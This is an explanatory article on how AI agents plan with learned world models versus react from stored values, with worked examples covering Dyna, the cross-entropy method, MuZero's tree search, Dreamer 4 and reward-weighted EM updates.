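# Planning with Imagined Futures versus Reactive Learning in AI Agents

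## What is the difference between planning ahead and reacting?

In AI and psychology, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a robot, or a chess program. Agents can choose their actions in broadly two ways, by reacting or by planning. Reacting means doing whatever past experience has made habitual in similar situations. Planning means predicting where each available action would lead and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. A commuter who drives her usual route while thinking about other things is reacting. If she hears on the radio that a bridge has closed and works out a detour before she gets there, she is planning, and she can do it even if she has never driven the detour.

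Much of the vocabulary for this contrast comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward. Learning is called model-based if the agent builds an explicit model of how its environment responds to actions, and model-free if it doesn't. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the two distinctions in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* relays their summary that preceding stimuli control habits, while consequences control goal-directed behaviour.

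### A junction, some food and some water

An agent stands at a junction where the left path leads to food and the right path leads to water. Reaching the food gives a reward of 10 and reaching the water gives a reward of 6, in arbitrary units. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, so being at the junction is one state and being at the food is another. Going left and going right are actions. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as junction, left, food, and its return is the total reward along the way, in this case 10. If the agent walked on from the food to the water, the longer trajectory would have a return of 16.

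A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. "At the junction, go left" is a policy, and so is "at the junction, toss a coin". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's task and its full history of observations and actions to probabilities over actions. The history matters because a single observation rarely reveals the full state. For example, a path can look the same from the junction even after the food at its end has rotted.

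Returns are often uncertain. Suppose that on three days in ten some other animal gets to the food first, and that the agent cannot tell from the junction which days those are. A trip to the left then returns 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing with probability 0.3, so its expected return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In general, the expected return of a policy is the probability-weighted average of the return over every trajectory the policy could produce:

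J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × R(τ), summed over all trajectories τ,

where π is the policy, P(τ | π) the probability of a trajectory under that policy, and R(τ) its return. Left beats right as long as the food is there more than 60% of the time. No single trip ever returns 7, though. Each one returns 10 or 0.

Most work in reinforcement learning has the agent maximise J or a variant of it. Zhu also averages over all the environments and tasks that a general-purpose agent might face. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

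The phrase "expectation maximisation" causes some confusion here because statisticians use it for the EM algorithm, which fits a model to data in which a relevant variable is hidden. Suppose the agent recorded how much food it found each day but didn't know on which days a rival had been there. The EM algorithm could estimate how likely each day was to be a rival day, use those estimates to refit the typical amount of food with and without a rival, and repeat both steps until the estimates stopped changing much. The algorithm doesn't choose actions. Some learning methods use it to raise expected return, which is probably why people confuse it with maximising expected return. Here the objective is always called "maximising expected return", and "EM" always means the algorithm.

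A value estimate is a learned number for the return an agent can expect from a state, or from an action in a state, such as "left = 10". A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict what follows from an action in a given state. At the junction, it would include the facts that left leads to the food and right leads to the water, and what each is worth. The value estimate reduces all this to one number and leaves out the reasons. The agent can apply the world model repeatedly to produce an imagined trajectory, called a rollout. The number of steps it looks ahead is its horizon.

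Zhu notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to models of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. A system that has only watched videos and can guess the next frame would meet this definition, but it would not be enough for choosing between left and right, because the agent needs predictions that depend on what it does. The narrower sense that matters for planning is a predictor that takes actions as input.

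### When the food spoils

Now the food rots, and the agent learns this away from the junction, for example by smelling it from behind a hedge while doing something else.

A planner changes one entry in its world model, setting the food's value to 0. The next time it reaches the junction, it predicts that left leads to the food and a reward of 0, and that right leads to the water and a reward of 6, so it goes right without first having to make a bad trip. *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, gives this as one reason to learn models: the rewards in a task may change while its layout and dynamics stay the same, and an agent with a model can keep the part that has not changed.

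A reactive agent has stored "left = 10" and "right = 6", and takes whichever action has the higher number. The smell behind the hedge does nothing to either number, because the agent revises a stored value only when it takes the action and sees what it gets. A common rule for the revision is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

With a learning rate of 0.1, each trip to the rotten food removes a tenth of the remaining estimate.

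| Wasted trip | Estimate for left before | Reward | Estimate for left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 0 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 0 | 5.90 |

The estimate doesn't drop below 6 until after the fifth trip, and the agent turns right on the sixth visit. By then it has given up 30 units of reward, five drinks of water at 6 each. About 59% of its estimate for left still reflects the time before the food spoiled.

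A higher learning rate would shorten the delay. At 0.5, a single bad trip lowers the estimate from 10 to 5. But the agent still has to make that first bad trip at any learning rate, and a high rate makes its estimates more sensitive to noise. In the version where the food is there seven days in ten and left is worth 7 on average, an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 will abandon the left path after one unlucky day. Because it revises only the values of actions it takes, it may never go back and discover that left was the better choice.

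The planner's speed is also a drawback when its model is wrong. If the smell came from something else and the food was fine, the planner would switch to water just as promptly and lose 4 units on every visit. It would get no evidence of its mistake from the junction, because it would no longer go left.

The second agent is reactive even though it compares two numbers before it moves. Both numbers summarize past rewards, and the agent derives neither from a prediction of what now lies at the end of the path. *Model-Based RL* separates "reflexes/habits", which map a state directly to an action, from "emotions/intuition", which are stored value estimates, and "thinking", which uses a model. Here, the first two both count as reactive. A reactive policy, or reflex for short, is a learned mapping from the situation to an action that the agent applies without comparing predicted consequences.

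The example also depends on the reflex's input. If that input included a memory of the smell as well as the junction, and its training had included plenty of spoiled food, the reflex could learn to turn right immediately, and its behavior would look the same as the planner's. Zhu's definition of a policy allows for this, since the policy takes the whole history as input. The planner's advantage over such a reflex is that it can avoid the spoiled food without learning from earlier episodes of spoilage, provided it has information about where the path goes and what is there.

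### Planning beforehand and planning on the spot

In a textbook passage that *Model-Based RL* reproduces, Sutton and Barto define planning broadly, as any computation that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy". The definition does not specify when this computation happens, although the timing matters a good deal.

The planner at the junction was planning at decision time. Alver and Precup describe this as a computation that outputs one action for the current state: the agent typically runs its model forward from that state, estimates how good each option is, acts, and then usually discards the intermediate results. In background planning, the agent uses imagined experience to keep improving a stored value estimate, often for many states other than its current one, and looks up the answer when it has to act.

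The junction example also illustrates background planning. Suppose the agent goes home after smelling the rot and, before its next outing, uses its model to imagine walking left five times. Each imagined trip ends at spoiled food with a reward of 0 and lowers the stored value as a real trip would, from 10 to 9 and eventually to 5.90. When the agent reaches the junction in the morning, it looks up the stored values, 5.90 for left and 6 for right, and turns right without simulating anything. With only four imagined trips, it would still have gone left. An observer who saw only its behavior at the junction could not distinguish it from the agent that planned on the spot, and an engineer who inspected only the final lookup would take it for a pure reflex.

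Background planning is planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, but it produces a policy that acts reactively. From here on, "planning" alone means planning at decision time, and "background planning" means imagined practice beforehand.

According to Alver and Precup, researchers developed decision-time methods mainly for settings such as board games, where the program knows the rules exactly and has a set amount of computation for each move. Researchers developed background methods for simple grid mazes and video games, where the agent has to learn the model and usually has to respond fast. This division has weakened since programs began to learn their own models and plan with them at decision time.

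### The range in between

Few real systems only plan or only react. Suppose there is a clearing between the junction and the food, so that the food is two steps away. The agent has a correct world model that includes the rot, but it also has a stored value of 10 for standing in the clearing, learned before the food rotted. With a horizon of one step, it correctly predicts that left leads to the clearing, uses the stored value of 10, and goes left. With a horizon of two steps, it simulates reaching the food, finds a reward of 0, and goes right. The one-step agent is planning by any reasonable standard, but it makes the same mistake as a reactive agent because it relies on an outdated value where its simulation ends.

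Most planners in use today have this mixed form, since simulating every future to its end usually takes too much computation. Alver and Precup sort decision-time planners by how much they search. Some do no search and run rollouts under an existing policy to see which first action works out best. Some search exhaustively and ignore the existing policy. Others search part of the way, then finish with rollouts, stored value estimates, or both. In tasks that call for fast responses, Alver and Precup found that classical decision-time planners, which sit at one extreme or the other, performed worse than background planners. Modern ones, which usually combine partial search with learned values, matched or beat background planners, both when the agent had to learn its model as it went and when it had to carry its knowledge over to a changed task. They attribute this partly to the fact that a decision-time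 planner can still improve on its stored policy at the moment of use.

The reactive end of the range is also blurred. The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah of two agents that play noughts and crosses. One works through the possible continuations of the game to find the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically. If someone built the table by searching in advance, it contains the results of that search, although the agent doesn't look ahead during play. A commenter on the post argues for a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition. The commenter's evidence includes OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. The commenter says all three choose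 moves without an explicit model but seem fairly goal-directed. The same commenter later describes an agent that reliably gets out of mazes by following a hard-coded rule to keep its right hand on the wall, though it is hard to find a model in it.

These examples show that purposeful-looking behaviour is poor evidence of planning. They are less convincing as a case against the distinction itself, which concerns how an agent arrives at its action. If the rules of the game change, the table has to be replaced, while the searching player can keep using the same search once it is given the new rules.

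An agent's policy and forward model may not be separate parts. Zhu observes that a policy predicts an action from the context, while a forward model predicts the consequences of an action, and that both are conditional distributions that could be derived from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. One neural network can learn both. A large language model, which learns to predict the next word of text full of actions and their results, may learn some of each even if no one designed it to plan. But containing a forward model does not show that such a network compares possible futures before it acts, which depends on how it computes its actions.

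### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Craik (1943) gave an early and unusually concrete account of planning ahead. Craik hypothesized that thought translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the results back into actions or expectations about events. Machines already did something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations in the same way the tide does. Craik required a model to share only this "relation-structure" with the thing it modeled. Engineers tested a small model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because trying out hull designs at full size would have been too expensive. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives, pick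 the best and respond to future situations before they arose.

Craik offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that there was little physiological evidence for it. He also recognized that a model differs from what it imitates, so it is bound to break down somewhere.

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, without naming a source, as saying that thinking ahead "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett built this remark into a scheme called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Darwinian creatures, whose designs natural selection fixes before birth, are at the lowest level. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that succeed, which works well "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". Popperian creatures test their options internally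 first and discard the worst. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are at a higher level and improve their internal testing with tools that others have made, especially words.

In these terms, the agent that needed five bad trips is Skinnerian and the one that needed none is Popperian. If the food had been poisonous instead of worthless, the Skinnerian agent might have died after its first trip. Dennett also says that the Popperian agent's inner testing ground must contain a great deal of information about the outer world, because its results would otherwise be useless.

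In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) doubts that each floor of Dennett's tower replaces the one below, as the image suggests. He prefers overlapping categories, in which a creature that gains a new ability keeps the old ones, and he adds a group that Dennett left out. Humean creatures learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, without trial and error over their own actions. This kind of learning is extremely widespread and occurs even in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. In the survey Godfrey-Smith relies on, learning from the consequences of one's actions is rarer, and every animal group known to do it can also learn by association. He warns, though, that the two are hard to separate in experiments and that a missing report may only mean nobody has looked properly. Prediction alone falls well short of planning, since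 Pavlov's dog anticipates the food without comparing two imagined futures and choosing between them.

Reinforcement learning researchers built the idea into working programs. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of designs in which a single learning process alternates between the real world and a learned model of it. Real and imagined experience update the same stored values, much as the agent's imagined trips to the rotten food did. Sutton called the imagined part "execution-time planning", which now sounds like planning at the moment of decision. Dyna is now the textbook case of background planning, because the agent chooses its next action from the stored values, which imagined practice has already improved.

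## How does an agent choose among futures it has never experienced?

At the junction, the planner had only two futures to compare, but most tasks offer far more. Atari video games have up to 18 actions at each step, and 18 actions allow over a quadrillion sequences of 12 steps. A robot arm that can move by any amount has infinitely many possible sequences. The agent has experienced almost none of these futures and can simulate only a tiny fraction of them.

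A world model at least lets the agent define what it is looking for. Starting from the current state s and looking H steps ahead, it wants the actions

(a₁*, …, a_H*) = argmax E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | s, a₁, …, a_H ],

where r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards, E is their average over the model's rollouts, and "argmax" means the actions that make this average as large as possible. The formula resembles the expected return of a policy, with two differences. The average runs over what the model predicts, which may differ from what the world would do. Zhu calls the habit of treating a learned model as if it were the real environment "certainty equivalence". The formula also rates a fixed list of actions, while a policy can respond to surprises along the way.

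### Sampling and refining

Suppose a trolley stands at position 0 on a straight track, with food 5 metres ahead. It makes two moves, each of any length, forwards or backwards. Its world model predicts that each move adds its length to the position. The only reward comes after the second move and equals 10 minus the distance to the food in metres. The trolley's controller draws five pairs of moves at random from a bell curve centred on 0 and runs each pair through the model.

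| Candidate | First move | Second move | Predicted end | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The controller keeps the two best candidates, A and B. Their first moves average 1.5 and their second moves average 2, so it draws the next five pairs from narrower bell curves centred on those averages. Suppose the best two of the new batch are (2, 3) and (1.8, 2.6), with predicted returns of 10 and 9.4. Their average, (1.9, 2.8), would end at 4.7, with a predicted return of 9.7. More rounds would probably get closer to 10, but this controller stops here. It has found a good plan even though the trolley may never have moved 1.9 metres and then 2.8 metres before.

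This procedure is the cross-entropy method. The controller makes only the first move of the plan it finds. If the wheels slip and the trolley stops at 1.5 metres instead of 1.9, the rest of the old plan would leave it at 4.3, so the controller searches again from 1.5 for moves that cover the remaining 3.5 metres. This cycle of planning several steps, taking the first, observing the result and planning again is called model predictive control. Replanning corrects for the slip, but the model will keep predicting that the wheels grip unless the agent also learns from what it saw.

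In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) used this method in PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. For every decision, PlaNet samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, keeps the best 100, and refits its bell curves to them. It does this ten times, for a total of 120,000 predicted steps per action. To reduce the computation, the model predicts in a latent space, where a compact list of numbers summarizes the situation, and generates no images while planning. The model's predictions are partly random, so a careful estimate of the expected return would need many rollouts of each sequence. Hafner and colleagues found that one was enough, and used the computation to try more sequences.

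Refitting by averaging can fail when the two best candidates pass an obstacle on opposite sides, because their average runs straight into it, though later rounds usually settle on one side. PlaNet also fits a separate bell curve to each action, so it cannot record how one action should depend on another. The trolley's result depends on the sum of its two moves, for example, so a long first move should go with a short second one. The version in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) also fits the correlations between actions. If the model is a neural network, the agent can instead compute how a small change to each action would alter the predicted result, and adjust the whole sequence accordingly. According to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), researchers often prefer sampling to such gradient methods because it performs better in navigation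 and in tasks where a robot touches things.

An agent can score imagined futures by their distance from a goal instead of by reward. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) give their agent an image of the result they want, such as a block in its target position. One network turns the current image and the goal image into latent states, another predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and the cross-entropy method searches for the sequence whose predicted final state has the smallest squared distance from the goal state. The training data contain images and actions but no rewards. The recorded behaviour doesn't have to be good, as long as it covers enough of how the environment works. Maes and colleagues also note that a longer planning horizon lets the agent look further ahead but takes more computation, and that the model's errors build up with every predicted step.

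### Growing a tree

If two sequences start with the same three actions, their first three predicted states are the same. A sampling planner computes those states twice, while a tree search stores them once. In the tree, the current situation is the root and each action is a branch, and the search extends the branches that look most promising.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which does this without knowing the rules of the game. It learns three functions. The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function estimates the value of a hidden state and assigns a probability to each action. Those probabilities, known as the policy prior, are a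 reflex in the sense used here, and MuZero uses them to guide its search.

The search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each begins at the root with selection: at every state already in the tree, MuZero follows the action with the highest score,

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the action's average return in earlier simulations, P(a) is its prior probability, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is large for actions with a high prior probability that the search has rarely tried.

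Suppose the prior at the junction gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2. After nine simulations, left has eight visits and an average value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and right has one visit and an average value of 0.6. Left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.83. Right scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 ≈ 0.98, so the tenth simulation goes right even though the prior favors left.

The simulation continues until it takes an action not yet in the tree. MuZero then expands the tree by calling the dynamics function once to get the new state and reward, and the prediction function once to get that state's value and action probabilities. It uses the stored value estimate instead of playing on to the end of the game, just as the planner with a one-step horizon used the value of the clearing, and the estimate can be out of date in the same way.

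In the last stage, backup, MuZero adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end, discounting for delay, and updates the average for each action on the path. If going right brought a predicted reward of 0.2, the next step brought nothing and the new state has a value of 0.7, the simulation is worth 0.9 without discounting. This raises the average for right from 0.6 to (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. Right then scores about 1.01 against 0.85 for left, so the next simulation goes right again.

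After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its real action according to the visit counts. These are more reliable than average values because one lucky simulation can give an action a high average, but an action gets many visits only if its score stays high over repeated simulations. In training, the probability of each action is proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the action's visit count and T is the temperature. With 38 visits for right and 12 for left, a temperature of 1 gives right a probability of 76%, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to 99%. Schrittwieser and colleagues lower the temperature in stages, so that the agent explores early in training and later nearly always takes the most visited action.

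MuZero searches to choose each action and also trains on the results. It adjusts its policy prior towards the visit counts, so that the policy would favour from the start the actions that the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The improved policy could also act without search. MuZero adjusts its value estimates towards the rewards that followed plus the search's estimate of what came later. One variant searches old games again with the latest network to produce better targets.

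### Practising in imagination

Background planners do all their simulating before they act. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes the general procedure as a loop. The agent takes some real steps and uses each one to update its model and its policy or value estimates. It then takes some imagined steps. In each one, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and updates its policy or value estimates again. With zero imagined steps, the method is model-free. If the real and imagined updates follow the same rule, the method is Sutton's Dyna.

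In tasks with several steps, the rule used for the rotten food needs one addition. The agent moves its estimate towards the reward plus the stored value of the best action in the next state, so the effect of a reward can spread backwards from state to state. If the model wrongly predicts that a real state leads to a very valuable one, the agent will overrate the real state, and that error can spread backwards too. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest running the model in reverse, from a real state to an imagined predecessor, because a mistake then corrupts the value of a state that may not exist.

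A much larger example is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained to play the video game Minecraft entirely from recorded play. Finding a diamond there requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video from earlier video and, where the recording includes them, the player's actions.
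2. The agent gains a policy, which learns to imitate the recorded players, and a reward predictor.
3. The policy practises inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment; the policy picks actions, the model generates what follows, and the reward predictor scores it.

A value estimate accounts for rewards that would come after the rollout ends. In the third phase, training makes an action more likely if its imagined return was at least as high as the value estimate and less likely if it was lower. Only the sign of the difference affects the update, not its size. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the imitation policy it started as. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its full amount.

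When Dreamer 4 plays, its policy chooses actions from the representations that the world model's network computes from the screen, without generating or comparing possible futures. The policy learned its reactions from imagined futures that no player in the recordings experienced.

### Memories as a model

Dyna learns from steps imagined by a model, but it isn't obvious why an agent should learn a model when it could just keep its memories. Many model-free agents use experience replay, which stores every transition as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and later reuses these transitions for learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that such a memory already behaves like a model. Given a stored state and action, it returns the reward and next state that followed, and this prediction is exactly right if the environment has no randomness.

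They argue that a learned model should not beat replay if it only supplies single steps from states the agent has already seen. A model that fits every observed transition perfectly would produce the same updates as replay when used to repeat those transitions, and an imperfect model would add errors to them. In their tests on Atari games, a replay-based agent did learn from less data than an earlier agent with a learned model. They count replay as planning because they define planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour.

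The equivalence holds only for experiences the agent has stored. In a rich environment, the current state rarely matches a stored one exactly, and even when it does, the memory records only what followed the action the agent took at the time. Looking ahead from the current state therefore requires a model that can generalize, and the cross-entropy method and MuZero both plan this way.

### Writing out what would happen

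Language models can generalize across situations that nobody could list in advance, and some agents use them as world models that describe future states in plain text. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent on simulated household tasks and online shopping, among others. One language model proposes actions, and a second predicts in words what the environment would look like after each one. The two models alternate for a number of steps that the agent chooses at each decision. The agent then checks the imagined trajectory for progress and problems before it picks a real action. If it chooses zero steps, the trajectory is empty and the agent acts as an ordinary policy.

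Other designs don't need words to plan. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two driving systems. LCDrive alternates proposed actions with predicted latent states, and FutureX switches on its world model only when the traffic scene is complicated enough.

Not all reasoning before an action is simulation, however. At the junction, a language model might write that animals need food, that food is on the left, and that it should therefore go left. This reasoning may be useful, and van Hasselt and colleagues' definition of planning might even cover it, but it doesn't predict what any action would lead to. It is extra computation, like doing long multiplication on paper. The model would be simulating if it wrote instead that going left would lead to rotten food, worth 0, and going right would lead to water, worth 6, so right is better. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free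 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the narrower definition of planning that is usual in reinforcement learning, in which the agent consults a world model to find out which actions would have good consequences from its current state.

Written reasoning is planning in that sense only if it predicts what would follow from an action the agent has not yet taken, and that prediction affects the choice. A model could write the second passage to justify a choice to go right that it had already made. If someone changes "rotted" to "fresh" partway through the passage and the model still goes right, the prediction did not affect its choice.

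We also can't tell from the name of a prompting method whether an agent forecasts the results of its actions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step, but its reasoning may not include forecasts. ReAct, another common method, alternates reasoning with real actions, so the agent can find out what an action does by taking it.

Futures generated as video need the same scrutiny. Zhu describes models that generate both future video and actions, in either order. A model can propose an action and then predict what the camera would see, which allows it to compare several actions. Or it can first predict what the camera will see and then infer which action would bring that about, in which case it may generate the video without considering any alternative. Generating video may not even be necessary when choosing actions. Zhu cites a system called Fast-WAM that learned to predict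 video during training, then acted about as well as similar systems without generating video when choosing actions.

### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be absent from the training data in at least three ways. The agent may face a new sequence of familiar transitions, a new goal in a familiar world, or new dynamics, where the same action in the same state now has a different result. A world model helps much more with some of these than with others, as a map of four places, A, B, C and D, can show.

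The agent has experienced two episodes. In the first, it started at A, went forward to B, turned left and arrived at C, where it found nothing. In the second, it started at B, turned right and arrived at D, where it found food worth 10. It has never gone from A to D.

| Episode | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | forward | B | 0 |
| 1 | B | left | C | 0 |
| 2 | B | right | D | 10 |

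The agent is now at A. If it judges actions by the returns of whole episodes that began there, its only figure for going forward is 0. A planner with a horizon of two steps uses the three rows as a world model. It simulates forward then left, which returns 0, and forward then right, which returns 10, and chooses the second. The agent has experienced each of these transitions before, but has never gone forward and then right.

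Replay can also find this route. If the agent replays the rows from top to bottom with a learning rate of 1, turning right at B gets a value of 10 on the first pass. Going forward from A gets a value of 10 on the second pass, because it leads to a state whose best action is worth 10. The stored transitions are the whole model here, and van Hasselt and colleagues' argument applies in full.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a model is only a table with a separate entry for every state and action, learning it first narrows down the possible values no further than learning values directly. If the world has some regularity that the model can capture, learning the model first can rule out more possible values.

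They illustrated this with nine-cell mazes. The training data covered every move in every maze with one wall, and some of the moves in certain mazes with two walls. When the data from the two-wall mazes covered only the path to the goal, an agent learning values from stored data chose a wrong move in at least one cell in most of its runs. Agents that practised in a learned model chose correctly, because the model had learned that walls block movement and could apply this rule to moves missing from the data. When the data covered only the moves from the cell furthest from the goal, agents using ten-step rollouts still succeeded, but those using one-step rollouts failed. With no data from the two-wall mazes, every agent failed, because imagined practice always started from a recorded state. Young and colleagues note that planning at the moment of decision would help here, because it starts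 from wherever the agent is.

The moves in those mazes were new, but they followed a familiar rule. Suppose instead that a landslide on the four-place map diverts the right-hand path at B so that it ends at C. The agent's model still predicts D and a reward of 10. Its two episodes contain no evidence of the landslide, and more simulation won't reveal it, because every rollout uses the same outdated row. The agent can correct the row after it takes the path and ends up at C. To anticipate the change before then, it needs an outside warning or a model that has learned from other landslides. Zhu makes a similar point about language models, whose training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

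Even the easiest kind of novelty can cause trouble for a neural network, which has no separate rows to combine. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the returns its model predicted with the true returns for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The error tended to be larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. The model had less training on those actions, although the rules of the tasks were the same. The researchers found that the policy prior limits the effect of these errors by keeping the search close to actions that the model predicts well, but this also keeps the search away from unusual plans.

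### When the goal changes

A new goal does not change the dynamics, so a planner should handle it as easily as it handled the spoiled food. Suppose C, where the agent found nothing of value, has a pond. The agent was not thirsty then, but now it is, and water is worth 20. The agent can plan for this only if its model predicts that C has a pond. In that case, it just needs to change the reward and plan again, and forward then left comes out best.

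MuZero's model would probably not record the pond. It is trained to predict rewards, values and action probabilities, and its hidden state does not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the scene. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the agent can make up its own rules for how the game works, so long as planning with them gives accurate results. While water was worth nothing, the hidden state for C could be identical to that of any other worthless place without making the model's predictions less accurate. This saves a great deal of effort because a model of a video game, for example, does not have to predict scenery that never affects the score.

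The drawback appears when the agent becomes thirsty, because the reward predictions, the value estimates at the ends of the branches, and the policy prior that guides the search are all wrong. Replacing those parts may not be enough, since the hidden state may lack the information a new reward predictor would need to predict water at C. The agent would then have to retrain the model itself, using old recordings if they show the pond or new experience if they don't.

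Models that predict more of the scene are better placed to take on new tasks. PlaNet learns to reconstruct camera images during training, although it doesn't use the reconstructions to plan. An earlier version of Dreamer, the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned its representations mainly by reconstructing what it observed and less from rewards. For a new task, such an agent still needs a new way to score its rollouts, but it can keep its knowledge of how the world works. The model in *LeWorldModel* never learns from rewards at all, and its user supplies the goal as a picture at decision time.

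But leaving rewards out of training doesn't ensure that a model keeps the information a future goal will need. *LeWorldModel* predicts latent states without reconstructing images. A network trained only to do that can give every image the same latent state, which makes its predictions perfectly accurate but useless for distinguishing A, B, C and D. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training objective that forces the latent states to spread out. Even so, a small pond at the edge of the picture might barely change the latent state, so a planner that measures its distance from the goal in latent space could miss the water.

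## What can an agent learn by averaging over past trajectories?

An agent without a world model can still learn by averaging over its past trajectories. It can repeat actions that tended to come before high returns and drop those that tended to come before low ones, without predicting where any action leads. Much of today's AI training takes this form. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes how developers of language models sample many answers, keep the ones that meet some criterion, such as being correct, and train the model to imitate them.

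### Weighting each trajectory by its return

One long-standing method uses the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an earlier learning rule of Hinton's corresponds to a form of EM. They used this connection to find conditions that guarantee the rule will raise the average return, even when it makes large changes to the policy's parameters in one step.

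The agent collects a batch of trajectories τ₁ to τₙ with its current policy, weights each one in proportion to its return, and refits the policy to the weighted batch:

wᵢ = R(τᵢ) / (R(τ₁) + … + R(τₙ))

π_new = argmax Σ wᵢ × log π(actions in τᵢ)

Here π(actions in τᵢ) is the probability that a candidate policy assigns to the actions the agent took in τᵢ. The refit makes the actions in high-return trajectories more probable. The agent then collects a new batch with the new policy and repeats the process.

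The EM algorithm needs a hidden variable, which in the earlier example was whether a rival had been at the food that day. Here, we treat each return as proportional to the probability that its trajectory counts as a success, so the method needs returns that are never negative. The hidden variable is which trajectory a given success came from, and each trajectory's weight is the probability that the success came from it.

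If the policy is a table that can set the probability of every action in every state separately, the refit has an exact solution:

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, and V(s) is the average return from following the old policy from s onward. An action's new probability is the fraction of the total return that came from taking it. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derived this form for tasks with many steps.

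Suppose an agent has three actions. A always returns 5. B returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. The agent has never tried C. It has tried A and B ten times each, and B returned 10 once. The total return was 60, of which 50 came from A, so A's new share is 50/60, or 5/6. At these shares the average return is 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 26/6, of which 25/6 comes from A, so the next update raises A's share to 25/26.

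| Updates | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 25/26 | 1/26 | 0 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 125/126 | 1/126 | 0 | 4.97 |

The odds of A over B grow fivefold with every update because A's average reward is five times B's. C's probability stays at zero because each update multiplies the current probability.

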